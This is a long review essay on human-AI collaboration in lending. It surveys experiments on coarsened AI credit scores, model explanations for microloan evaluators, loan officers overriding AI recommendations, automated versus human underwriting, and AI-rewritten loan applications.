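People who neglect the AI to different degrees should need different cut-offs. Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore fitted a statistical model that estimates how much weight each specialist gives the AI and how readily they approve loans. The data included only ten decisions per specialist in each condition, so the model also uses information from similar specialists. They then used the model to predict how well each specialist would do with each signal on 1,000 new applications.

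According to these predictions, 55% of specialists should keep the cut-off of 50, 30% should get 70 and 15% should get 30. Average accuracy would then be 2.5 points higher than if everyone had a cut-off of 50. This is a forecast based on data from the first experiment, in which nobody received a personalised signal.

In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a follow-up to test the prediction on 200 to 300 loan staff. In the first stage, everyone would use five kinds of display. In the second, half would receive a cut-off based on their own earlier decisions, a quarter the standard cut-off, and a quarter one of the displays that had worked best on average. The study was due to finish by 14 June 2025, but the registry entry was last updated two weeks before then and contains no results. A newer abstract of the coarsening paper on Dreyfuss's website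 mentions only the gain from the universal cut-off, so the benefit of personalising the cut-off remains unproven.

Letting reviewers choose their own display may not work well either. At the end of the first experiment, 69 participants chose the full score for their remaining decisions, 45 chose a two-way signal and 35 chose no AI. Half of those who had done best with a two-way signal chose the full score. Those who chose the signal often wanted a cut-off above 50. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest this is because lenders train staff to look for clearly good applicants. That habit would make sense at work if defaults cost more than missed loans, but it lowered participants' bonuses in the experiment.

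### Evidence in favour of the full score

Agarwal and colleagues reached a different conclusion in an online experiment where lay people judged whether statements were true or false. An AI gave them the probability that each statement was true. For each probability, the researchers measured how often people who saw it judged the statement correctly, and used the results to predict how well people would do with other displays.

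Pooling scores replaces several probabilities with their average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people are right 60% of the time when the AI shows 50%, 64% when it shows 70%, and 80% when it shows 90%. If the interface shows the average, 70%, for both the 50% and 90% cases, people are right 64% of the time, compared with an average of 70% when they see the exact figures. The curve relating people's accuracy to the displayed probability had this general shape in the experiment, so the researchers predicted that showing the full probability would be best whenever a person made the final decision.

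A second round of the experiment supported this. People were significantly more accurate with the full probability than without AI, and about equally accurate when a "stoplight" with only three possible signals replaced the probability.

Several differences could explain why coarsening helped loan specialists and not fact-checkers. The fact-checkers had useful knowledge that the AI lacked. The prediction method also assumes that people respond to a range of scores averaging 70% as they would to an exact score of 70%. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that this assumption fails when the person and the AI use the same information. A loan file contains clues to the AI's score, so a reviewer who sees only "above 50" can still guess whether the score is nearer 55 or 95.

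The wording may matter too. Loan specialists saw a message beginning with "Yes" or "No", which is easy to take as advice to approve or refuse. Agarwal and colleagues expressed every signal as a probability to avoid such framing effects. Part of the gain in the lending experiment could therefore come from the plain "Yes" rather than from pooling scores. The poor results at 30 and 70 are consistent with this, because a "No" at 70 would discourage approval of many applicants who were more likely than not to repay. Specialists approved more applicants after either message when the cut-off was higher, so they took some account of it, but perhaps not enough. An experiment that varied the wording and the cut-off separately could test this explanation.

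Agarwal and colleagues also considered letting the AI decide some cases alone. The best design did this when the AI was confident and left the uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's probability on those remaining cases added almost nothing. The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the researchers repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger 2026 model, the best mix of people and AI was only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. For a lender that may automate decisions, which applications go to a reviewer could matter more than what the reviewer sees.

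### When the reviewer knows more than the model

In the lending experiment, reviewers had no information that the AI lacked, so every correct override was luck. A real loan officer may know why an applicant has a lawsuit on record or whether their family will help with repayments. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2025), a study of small business lending, finds that loan officers add more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they use more of this soft information.

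A coarse signal can prevent reviewers from using what they know about an applicant. Suppose two applicants both fall below the 50% cut-off. Starting from even odds of repayment, the AI's evidence multiplies the odds by 0.9 for the first applicant and 0.1 for the second, and the reviewer's own evidence multiplies them by 3 for both. The probabilities of repayment are then 73% and 23%. A reviewer who sees the scores and weighs all the evidence correctly approves the first applicant and refuses the second. If the screen shows only "below 50" and the two cases are equally likely, the reviewer has to use the average probability, 48%, and refuses both.

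In a secondary experiment, *Preference for Explainable AI* similarly found that explanations could improve decisions when they complemented people's private information, although participants undervalued the explanations. By July 2025, Dreyfuss and Hoong were running experiments in which reviewers have information that the AI lacks, such as what they learn in interviews. Until those results are available, the case for hiding the score is strongest for standardised loans, where the reviewer and the model have the same information.

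The equal bonuses are another limit. At the experiment's error rates, if 66 of 100 applicants would repay, specialists using the 50% signal would make about 55 good loans and 14 bad ones. If a good loan earns 10 and a bad one loses 40, the lender would lose about 17 overall, so refusing everyone would be better. With the full score, the lender would lose about 90. Specialists would presumably be more cautious with these payoffs, and the theory would put the cut-off at 80%. But nobody has tested whether reviewers follow a signal at 80% as well as they followed the one at 50%, where "above" conveniently meant "more likely than not to repay".

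Real reviewers may also have reasons to follow the AI that are unrelated to repayment. A US mortgage lender can more easily sell a loan that Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software has approved, and an underwriter may expect more blame for a default after overruling the model. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), whose work Dreyfuss and Hoong discuss, study people who face an extra penalty for errors made against a recommendation. In their model, withholding the recommendation when the AI is uncertain can help. Calibrated coarsening instead turns an uncertain score into a definite "Yes" or "No". That suits reviewers who neglect the AI, but a firm answer on a borderline application could discourage reviewers who already fear contradicting the AI from making the overrides a lender wants.

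## Giving loan evaluators more information and the model's reasons

Two field experiments tested the effect of giving more detail, rather than a coarse signal, to working loan evaluators, who decide on applications at a lender much as loan officers do. Some evaluators received far more data on each applicant than usual, and some could see the reasons behind the model's recommendation. Evaluators who had both and used the model made better decisions than the model made alone. In the loan experiments described so far, lay people who saw explanations never outperformed the model alone.

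Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) reports a two-stage experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Across the stages, Lu and Zhang varied how much the evaluators knew about an applicant, whether they worked with a model, and whether its recommendations came with reasons. *Better together* (2025), an article from Lu's school, the W. P. Carey School of Business, adds that the lender operates in China and describes the small and large files of applicant data. The small file had 12 items that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and repayment history with other microlenders. The large file added about 60 more, including purchases of alcohol and tobacco, phone use, spending on online gaming cards, and how often the applicant went to shopping malls, cinemas or hospitals.

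The design draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. Lu and Zhang expected people to switch to slow thinking when a task is hard and when they have a good example to learn from. The large file made the task hard, and the model's reasons served as the example.

Seventy items could just as easily overwhelm people. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment on car loans, human underwriters did about as well as an algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. Overall, the algorithm's loans had 6.8% lower default rates and earned 10.2% more profit. The underwriters and the algorithm worked separately, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have worked together.

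In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) gave evaluators either limited or rich information and either showed or hid the algorithm's reasons, creating four scenarios. According to Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, each evaluator first decided alone, then received the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision.

The two papers may not be independent evidence. Lu and Zhang worked on both, the same Chinese research grant funded both, and both varied the same two interface features. Neither abstract names the lender, so the experiments could share a company, evaluators or even applications. It is safer to treat them as one body of evidence than to count the second as a replication of the first.

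### What a default rate can miss

*Better together* gives these default rates for Lu and Zhang's experiment:

| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Evaluators, before the lender introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone, with the large file | 10.6% |
| AI alone, with the large file | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the large file, the AI and its reasons | 3.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the model. With the large file, replacing evaluators with the AI prevented 54 defaults per 1,000 loans. Bringing evaluators back and showing them the AI's reasons prevented another 21, a 40% cut in the AI's own default rate. Lu and Zhang report that the difference between joint and machine-only decisions was statistically significant. Evaluators did not improve on the model's results when they had the large file without the reasons, or the reasons without the large file.

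Evaluators with the small file did better with the AI and its reasons than alone. W. P. Carey School of Business reports that defaults fell by 2.5%, apparently meaning percentage points. The evaluators may have improved only because they had a good model to follow.

The article gives no sample sizes, margins of error or approval rates. The approval rates matter most, because a lender can lower its default rate by refusing more people. Suppose the AI approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 31 of them default, a rate of 5.2%. If evaluators then refuse 100 of the 600 and catch 15 of the defaulters, the rate falls to 16 in 500, or 3.2%. That is about the same fall as in the table, but most of the overrides would be mistakes, because 85 of the 100 people refused would have repaid. The lender might still make more money if defaults are expensive enough.

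A default rate can also hide an improvement. If the evaluators instead approve 30 applicants whom the AI would have refused, and 28 of them repay, the total becomes 33 defaults among 630 loans. The rate is still 5.2%, although nearly all the overrides were correct.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring both correct approvals and correct refusals. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* reports that the final decisions were better on both measures than those of the evaluators alone or the algorithm alone. The journal's editors write in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* that joint decisions did better in all four scenarios. Lu and Zhang, however, found an advantage over the machine in only one combination.

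The choice of measure could explain the discrepancy. In the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that well-judged disagreement with the model reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad loans. The default rate would barely change as a result of fewer wrongful refusals. A lender could not repeat the comparison from its ordinary records, because they show repayment only for the loans it approved (the selective labels problem).

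In Wang and colleagues' experiment, showing evaluators the model's reasons increased the benefit of working with the model when they had rich information, but reduced it when they had limited information. A lender with only a dozen facts about each applicant might therefore do better to hide the reasons.

### How conflicting reasons can expose a mistake

Wang and colleagues found that when the algorithm contradicted itself, evaluators were more likely to disagree with it at the right time. ASU News quotes Lu describing these contradictions as cases where the factors behind a recommendation seem inconsistent with each other or don't fit the applicant.

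A hypothetical applicant runs a breakfast stall and wants a loan for a second cart. The model recommends refusal. Its reasons include two drawn from her phone's location. She spends every day on the same few streets, which counts in her favour as a sign of a stable life, but she is never at an office or factory during working hours, which counts against her as a sign that she has no job. A third reason is that she buys a lot of coffee, which the model has learned to associate with overspending.

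An evaluator who sees only "refuse" and seventy items has little idea which to check. The model's reasons narrow the search, because someone with no job would be unlikely to keep such a regular routine. The evaluator then finds weekly orders of paper cups and small payments arriving every morning in the file, and realises that the applicant is buying coffee as stock for a business. The refusal now looks like a mistake, so the evaluator approves the loan.

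An evaluator with the small file could not have found the paper cups. The model's reasons would probably have been a low stated income and a large loan, which the evaluator had already seen. Repeating them would make the refusal look better supported without giving the evaluator anything new to check. This may be why reasons helped when evaluators had rich information and did harm when they had limited information, though the example only illustrates the theory.

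The evaluator here has no data that the model lacks, only general knowledge of how people run food stalls. Lu and Zhang similarly report that evaluators connected newly available facts with ones they had overlooked, and that these connections could correct the model's mistakes. So even without private information about the borrower, a reviewer may be able to improve on a model. The loan specialists in the coarsening experiment had much less to work with, because they saw only eight facts per applicant.

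According to Lu, showing the reasons made evaluators' overrides more accurate without substantially increasing how often they disagreed with the algorithm. In a hypothetical example, a model is right on 900 of 1,000 applications. Without reasons, evaluators override it 60 times, 25 correctly and 35 wrongly, which lowers the number of correct decisions to 890. With reasons, they override it 65 times, 45 correctly and 20 wrongly, which raises the number to 925.

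A simpler possible explanation is that a mixed list of reasons indicates a borderline application, where a model is more likely to be wrong. Almost every applicant has some points in favour and some against, so a mixed list is not in itself a contradiction. If evaluators were responding to how borderline the application was, a well-calibrated confidence figure might have warned them equally well. Separating the two explanations would require a group that saw a confidence figure but no reasons, which was not one of the four scenarios.

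Research on lending decisions made without AI recommendations gives some support to the idea that a model's reasons direct evaluators' attention. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* finds that loan officers use only a small part of the useful financial data in a file. They concentrate on striking signals, such as a large jump in cash flow, and treat them as red flags to ask more about. An odd reason from the model could also prompt further questions.

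Reasons may also tell people whether the model has already counted what they know. The editors' introduction describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) on forecasting demand, in which people tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's using the same weights every time. Suppose a loan evaluator puts the risk of default at 40%, the model puts it at 20%, and the evaluator always settles on 30%. That is too close to the model's estimate if the evaluator's higher figure comes from a lawsuit the model has no record of, and too far from it if the figure comes from a low income the model has already taken into account. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that telling people which inputs the algorithm used helped them judge when to depart from its forecast.

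### Why more disagreement stops helping

An evaluator who never disagrees with the model gets the same results as the model, so some disagreement is necessary to beat it. But Wang and colleagues found that the effect of disagreement was nonlinear, and Lu says that too much of it made decisions worse.

The reason is easiest to see if evaluators review the recommendations in order, from most to least suspicious. The table continues the invented example in which evaluators see the model's reasons and the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 applications.

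| Total overrides | Added overrides that are right | Added overrides that are wrong | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 900 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 920 |
| 65 | 15 | 10 | 925 |
| 140 | 25 | 50 | 900 |

The first 40 overrides correct the obvious mistakes. After 140, the evaluators have corrected 70 of the model's 100 errors but introduced 70 of their own. An extra override helps only if it is more likely than not to be right, and when the model is accurate, evaluators soon run out of suspicious cases.

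This rule assumes that both kinds of error cost the same. If a loan breaks even at a 91% chance of repayment, as in the earlier example, refusing an applicant the model would approve saves the lender money whenever the chance of default is above 9%. Nine out of ten applicants refused this way could have repaid their loans, and the refusals would still save money overall. A lender that judges overrides by profit may therefore encourage the wrongful refusals that Lu wants human review to reduce.

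Lu recommends that lenders set rules for when evaluators may override the model, and regularly check how overrides affect both kinds of error. To learn whether evaluators were right to refuse loans the model would have approved, the lender would have to make some of those loans anyway.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether it helps if the evaluator and the algorithm make decisions in different ways. These differences led to more disagreement but did not add to the benefit of working together. An evaluator who gives home ownership much more weight than the model does, for example, will often overrule it on tenants, whether or not the model tends to be wrong about them. Choosing evaluators who make decisions differently from the model therefore helps only if they disagree with it when it is wrong.

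### The gender gap

Lu and Zhang found that giving evaluators both the large file and the model's reasons also narrowed gender gaps. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business, the AI had used online gaming as a key factor in creditworthiness. Men are more likely to play, so the factor introduced a gender bias when the AI decided alone. Lu and Zhang attribute both the narrower gap and the more accurate predictions to active rethinking by evaluators.

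This fits the account of how reasons help. A reviewer who reads that gaming had a large influence on a recommendation can ask whether gaming has any bearing on this applicant's ability to repay, and can look for better evidence elsewhere in the file. With only the recommendation, the reviewer would have no reason to think about gaming.

However, a gap can also narrow because the evaluators have the opposite bias. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* summarises another microloan study, by Lu with Hu, Huang and Li, in which human evaluators favoured women. If the AI in Lu and Zhang's experiment favoured men, evaluators like these would have narrowed the gap even without thinking harder. The gain in accuracy is some evidence against this explanation, but doesn't rule it out, since the evaluators could have improved some decisions by rethinking and shifted others by favouring women.

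Loan officers in Egypt showed the opposite bias. Jung (2025), in *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, gave 720 of them past business loan applications with randomised applicant names. They approved the same application 6.2% more often when it had a man's name, and most of the gap came from poor-quality loans. If an AI already favoured men, adding reviewers with this bias could widen the gap.

### Why reasons helped these evaluators

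In most of the experiments with lay people, explanations either made no clear difference or led people to accept more bad advice. In the two field experiments, the participants were professionals working with a lender, they had more information, and the model was better. Of these three differences, the field experiments varied only the amount of information, so the evidence about the effects of the other two is indirect.

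The information explanation fits the lay results well. Cau and Spano's applications had eleven attributes each, and the chat assistant experiment used the same dataset. Lu and Zhang's small file was only slightly larger, and professional evaluators couldn't improve on the model with it either. The lay experiments may have tested explanations in the conditions where they help least. None of these studies tested this directly by giving lay people a file with seventy items.

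More information helps evaluators only if it distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones. In another field experiment summarised on Lu's research page, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share of applicants who had used a large language model. When 15% to 30% had used one, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers with no change in defaults. At 60% to 75%, the applications were so alike that evaluators put in less effort and grew more reluctant to approve, so they turned away good borrowers without improving the quality of the loans they made.

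Expertise probably matters, since a lay person may not know what a stallholder's finances look like, but it isn't enough on its own. In the coarsening experiment, experienced loan specialists did worse than the AI, though they had short files and no reasons for its score. Even with expertise and the model's reasons, the evaluators in Lu and Zhang's experiment did better than the model only when they also had the large file.

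There is even less evidence on the effect of stakes. Evaluators at a lender may worry about their record or their job, while a participant in an online experiment stands to lose a few pence. Real stakes can also distort decisions. In *Rise of the Machines*, the algorithm's advantage over human underwriters was larger at thresholds where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

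The quality of the model can explain part of the difference but not all of it. Lu describes the algorithm as highly accurate and says that following it was usually sensible, whereas the lay experiments included many mistakes by design. An explanation that makes people more deferential does less damage when the advice is usually good. But deference alone could at most have brought the evaluators level with the algorithm. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, they beat it on both correct approvals and correct refusals, so they must have corrected more of its errors than they introduced.

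Deciding before seeing the advice probably doesn't explain the difference, because both the evaluators in Wang and colleagues' study and the lay people who used the chat assistant did this.

Two newer field experiments in microlending, both still under review, tested ways to make evaluators think harder without changing the information in the applicant's file. In one, Lu and colleagues prompted evaluators to take the applicant's perspective and consider their circumstances, and the evaluators deliberated more carefully and made more accurate decisions. In the other, they told evaluators that they were the main authority and the AI was there to assist. Evaluators then processed information more deeply, used the recommendations more selectively and felt more responsible, and the quality of their decisions did not fall. If these results hold up, a lender may get some of the benefit of active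 rethinking without buying sixty more pieces of data about each borrower.

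## When loan officers overrule the model in small business lending

The evaluators in the microloan experiments worked from the same data as the model, and sometimes overruled it when its reasons conflicted. Loan officers at a small business lender in Zhejiang, China, also interview each applicant, so they can learn things not in any file. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* compares their decisions on 18,490 loans from 2024 with the AI's recommendations.

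From 2016 to 2020, the lender's officers assessed borrowers. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system decided every application alone. The lender then hired experienced officers from other institutions and let them make the final decisions. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how far the model could offset high risks with higher rates. Competition was also pushing it towards a wider range of businesses, for which soft information probably matters more.

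### From the AI report to the final decision

A customer officer helps the applicant complete the application and collects financial statements. The model combines these with credit records, purchased data and spending records, for a total of over 20,000 variables. It then produces a report that recommends approval or refusal and gives a credit limit, an interest rate and a term. The report includes all three even when it recommends refusal, so an officer who disagrees has a starting point.

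The lender assigns each application at random to a loan officer, who reads the report and then meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes. The loan officer makes the final decision, sets the terms, and must write down the reasons and any new information from the meeting. Because officers see the advice before making a decision, researchers can't use the data to calculate their relative AI reliance (RAIR) or relative self-reliance (RSR).

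Officers departed from the recommendations a great deal:

| Average per approved loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (yuan) | 12,109 (estimated) | 13,153 |

The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. The data leave out every application that the officers turned down, so this figure is not the rate at which officers overrule refusals.

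### How much profit the officers added

The researchers measured an officer's contribution as

(profit under the officer's terms − hypothetical profit under the AI's terms) ÷ amount the borrower drew.

On average, officers added value equal to about 0.2% of the amount drawn, but they reduced profit on about 43% of loans. Their average profit per loan was 9% higher than the AI's estimated profit, and their credit limits were 27% higher, so they seem to have earned more by lending more, at a lower return on each yuan.

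The AI's side of this comparison is simulated, because nobody knows what borrowers would have done under the AI's terms. The researchers assume that each borrower would have drawn credit in proportion to the limit and repaid or defaulted as they actually did.

The researchers' worked example shows how much the first assumption matters. The AI recommends a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer grants 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower draws 100,000, and the lender makes a profit of 5,933. Since the AI's limit was half as large, the researchers assume the borrower would have drawn half as much under it, for a profit of 3,491. On this calculation, the officer's decision added 2,442 yuan in profit, or 2.4% of the amount drawn.

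But the AI's limit would have covered the full 100,000. If the borrower had drawn the same amount at the AI's higher rate, the profit would have been 2 × 3,491 = 6,982, and the officer would have cost the lender about 1.0%. The researchers point out that borrowers with larger limits drew correspondingly more. However, officers may give larger limits to borrowers who want more money, so this doesn't show what the same borrower would have done with a smaller limit.

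In a conference discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Miao Liu of Boston College was most troubled by its assumption about defaults. Suppose an officer grants a loan so large that the borrower can't repay it. The calculation assumes that the AI's smaller loan would have defaulted too, which hides much of the damage. It also gives the AI no credit for avoiding a default when it recommended refusing someone who later defaulted. We therefore can't tell from the study whether officers were right to overrule refusals.

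Defaults cost this lender less than they would many others. About 16% of borrowers were more than ten days late with a payment, but the lender usually recovered at least the principal. Among other methods, it pressures borrowers through their relatives and business contacts, and China has no personal bankruptcy. Most of the study's findings also hold among loans that never defaulted.

A harder problem is that the data exclude rejected applications, which privacy law prevents the lender from keeping. The lender did tell the researchers that officers rarely refuse a loan the AI recommends. Liu thinks the omission probably exaggerates the benefit of soft information, because officers may approve an application only when they have heard something reassuring.

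### What made an officer's changes better or worse

The researchers looked for signs of soft information in the officers' written comments. One officer noted that a borrower's son might help with repayments, and another that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. Other records showed when officers had personal ties to the borrower, were under pressure to approve more loans, or were likely to be tired.

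The table compares loans with and without each sign. One standard deviation of the officers' contribution is about 6.2% of the amount drawn.

| Sign in the records | Share of loans | Effect on officer's contribution (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft information** | | |
| Long comments | 25% | +0.059 |
| Business prospects | 14% | +0.035 |
| Family support | 13% | +0.075 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.071 |
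| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | +0.036 |
| **Ties, monitoring and sales pressure** | | |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −0.162 |
| Customer officer in a remote area | 13% | −0.097 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | 41% | −0.114 |
| **Algorithm aversion** | | |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −0.238 |
| Officer requests documents the AI has processed | 18% | −0.078 |
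| **Fatigue** | | |
| Approval during peak hours | 26% | −0.038 |
| Approval around a holiday | 5% | −0.062 |

These effects are small for any one loan. When a borrower draws 100,000 yuan, family support is associated with about 460 yuan more profit from the officer's changes, and a shared home province with about 1,000 yuan less. All twelve signs, plus the month, the industry and the individual officer, explain only about 3% of the variation.

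Sharing a home province with a borrower might have helped officers understand the borrower's circumstances, but the harm from leniency apparently outweighed any such benefit. Sales pressure also did harm. The lender creates it deliberately, using a large screen in the meeting room that shows how many loans each officer has approved. So displays other than the one showing the AI's advice can also affect a reviewer's decisions.

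The evidence for algorithm aversion is less convincing. The researchers reason that the AI is better at complex cases, so officers should change its terms less when a borrower has loans elsewhere, and the officers' dashboard marks these borrowers with a special tag. But officers may do worse on these loans because the loans are difficult. Asking for a document that the AI has already processed could be ordinary checking, and its effect is no longer significant once the analysis includes all twelve signs. One officer told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model", so some aversion is likely. But these signs can't measure it well or separate it from the honest underweighting of advice in Dreyfuss and Hoong's model of automation neglect.

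The measure of fatigue is also rough. One of the two peak hours, 10 to 11 a.m., begins only two hours after officers start work, so haste may explain the result at least as well as fatigue.

### Assessing officers on loan quality

Until July 2024, the lender did not explicitly consider loan quality when it assessed officers. It then began giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months.

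Officers seem to have used soft information better after the change. The gain associated with family support rose from 0.20% to 0.79% of the amount drawn (p = .02). The loss associated with a shared home province fell from 1.57% to 0.31%, and the loss associated with remote customer officers from 0.88% to 0.20%.

Other problems got worse. The loss when officers were behind their colleagues grew from 0.60% to 0.94%, and on borrowers with other loans it grew from 1.32% to 1.72%. Approvals in peak hours had made no difference before July but led to a 0.60% loss afterwards. The researchers suggest that officers relied less on the AI once they were accountable for defaults, and that the decisions tired them more. If so, accountability did not lead these officers to follow the model's advice to avoid blame.

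There was no comparison group, however, and at about the same time the lender separated its loan department from the department that finds applicants. Either change could have made officers less lenient.

### A slider for adjusting the recommendation

A randomised experiment gives better evidence on whether discretion helps, because it compares real payments with and without that discretion. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied suppliers that offer trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. The suppliers used Credit2B, a platform whose model scores each customer and recommends a credit line. The recommendation was a single number that suppliers could not change on the platform.

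In November 2018, the platform chose about half of 428 lenders at random and gave them a slider that started at the recommended credit line. They could move it towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive", and the platform encouraged them to do so if they had private information about a customer.

Many lenders could already overrule the model's recommendation, but their employers often required a credit report to document the loan, and some required a manager's approval. Moving the new slider changed the credit line in the report, so the paperwork matched the lender's decision. The slider made it easier to overrule the model but gave the lender no new information about the customer.

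Lenders with the slider increased their deviations from the model by 18% more than the control group. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, they had a 13% larger reduction in late payments and sent fewer debts to collection agencies.

The improvement came mainly from private companies without social media accounts. For listed companies and private companies with social media accounts, lenders without the slider did just as well as those with it. Public sources probably gave the model enough information about these companies. A lender might therefore make it easy to adjust the recommendation when the model has little information about a borrower, and harder when it has a lot.

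Discretion worsened payment when many suppliers competed for the same customer. But lenders with the slider also had a 68% larger increase in sales orders, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. A model trained only to predict late payment can't weigh that risk against the extra sales. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), describes the slider's effects as stronger in competitive markets, which is easy to misread as a larger improvement in credit risk there.

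The follow-up lasted only two months. The lenders with the slider also received an email, a webinar and a banner urging them to use what they knew, and this encouragement may have caused some of the effect.

### Human underwriters against a machine

Suppliers deal with their customers regularly, but car loan underwriters usually work through a dealer. In the *Rise of the Machines* experiment, a large US lender randomly assigned about two million applications to a machine or a human underwriter, resulting in about 140,000 loans. The machine's loans were 2.7 percentage points more profitable than those of the human underwriters, who charged 0.44 percentage points less interest.

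Incentives explain part of the difference. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters competed with other lenders for each loan and could offer a more attractive rate just below this limit. The loans they approved in this range went to riskier borrowers at lower rates. After 36 months, the machine's loans in the same range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans, and profit 7.5 points higher.

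Better information about borrowers would not remove this incentive to win business, and the results on sales pressure in China suggest that showing reviewers an AI recommendation doesn't either.

### When following the model costs most

A model learns from past loans, so its advice can become unreliable when conditions change. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared automated and human underwriting of US car loans before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Lenders tend to send easier applications to software, so to make the comparison fairer, Khoei looked at borrowers just above and below credit-score cut-offs at the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen. At Nissan, for example, a borrower with a score of 721 was noticeably more likely to get an automated decision than an otherwise similar borrower with 719.

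Before the pandemic, loans near these cut-offs defaulted at similar rates whether they were underwritten automatically or by a person. Afterwards, the automatically underwritten loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months and 14.3 points more likely within 36 months.

The second figure is startling, because only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months. It can't apply to automated loans in general. The method estimates the effect only for borrowers who got an automated decision because they were above a cut-off, about 8 in every 100 of those near it. A broader comparison gives a more believable result, with the 36-month default rate rising by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that also used human underwriters, though these lenders may have differed in other ways.

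After the pandemic began, human underwriters approved smaller loans with shorter terms than the software did. Khoei suggests that the underwriters realised payment relief and stimulus money had inflated credit scores, and that they anticipated layoffs in certain industries. This is plausible, but the data don't include their reasons. The automated loans also carried higher interest rates, which may have caused some of the extra defaults.

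Lenders couldn't retrain their models immediately, because it takes months to see which new loans default. The gap later narrowed, probably as they updated the models. A confidence figure could have the same weakness. If the training data contain no mass restaurant closures, the figure may be as high for a waiter's application in April 2020 as it was a year earlier.

Defaults at fully automated lenders rose most among riskier borrowers, such as those with low credit scores. In *Rise of the Machines*, the machine outperformed people most on riskier and more complex loans. After a shock, a lender may therefore lose most on the applications where it normally gains most by following the model.

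Lenders that used both software and human underwriters moved only 2.6% of their loans from software to people. Existing underwriters had little spare time, and new ones take a long time to train, so a lender has to build up human review before its model fails.

Khoei's underwriters assessed applications independently, without seeing all the information behind the software's decision to refer them. A reviewer who has spent years approving what the model recommends might have been slower to overrule it.

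### When a chatbot writes the application

Soft information is officers' main advantage over a model, but borrowers can now use chatbots to present themselves better in writing. Cong, Guo and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect in *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, using loan requests from 2007 and 2008 on Prosper, a US site where individuals funded each other's loans. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite the borrowers' descriptions to make the reason for the loan compelling and the borrower sound trustworthy. Ten people rated the original and rewritten texts, and their willingness to lend was about 1.5 points higher on a ten-point scale for the rewritten ones.

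The borrowers were no more likely to repay. Cong and colleagues trained a model to imitate the lenders' past decisions and gave it the rewritten requests. Its rate of funding borrowers who would default rose by 8.3 percentage points, more than doubling, and the return on investment fell from 23.9% to 14.5%. When the simulated lenders adapted by relying more on hard data such as credit records, the return recovered to 20.6%. The rewritten descriptions were more alike, which probably made it harder to tell good borrowers from bad ones.

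No real borrower or lender changed their behaviour in this simulation, and Prosper no longer uses written descriptions. But the simulation's result fits the microloan experiment in which evaluators rejected more good borrowers when most applicants had used a language model.

In a study of entrepreneurship and hiring, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* finds that AI-assisted writing can make screening more accurate when it helps experts more than non-experts, as it did for people from non-English-speaking countries. Lenders may also benefit from using AI themselves. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, found that default models were usually more profitable when they used loan assessments refined by ChatGPT instead of the human-written originals.

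In a live interview, the officer can ask follow-up questions that applicants can't answer in advance, however polished their application. Applicants could still rehearse with a chatbot, and none of these studies tested whether that makes the interview less useful.

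## Whether human review corrects a biased model

A loan model can disadvantage whole groups of applicants, and EU law relies partly on human reviewers to prevent this. In the microloan experiment, evaluators who had a large file and the model's reasons narrowed a gender gap. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested reviewers more directly by giving some of them a model that discriminated and telling them so.

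*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. Of these, 705 worked in retail banking and chose whom to lend to, and 706 worked in human resources and chose whom to hire.

### From a trust game to a loan decision

To get real applicants with known outcomes, the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries. For the lending version, they played a trust game as borrowers. They learned that a banker might lend them 100 points, worth €4.30, which would grow to 300, and they decided how many points, if any, to send back. On average, they chose to return 108. For the hiring version, the same people spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and got an average of 61 sums right.

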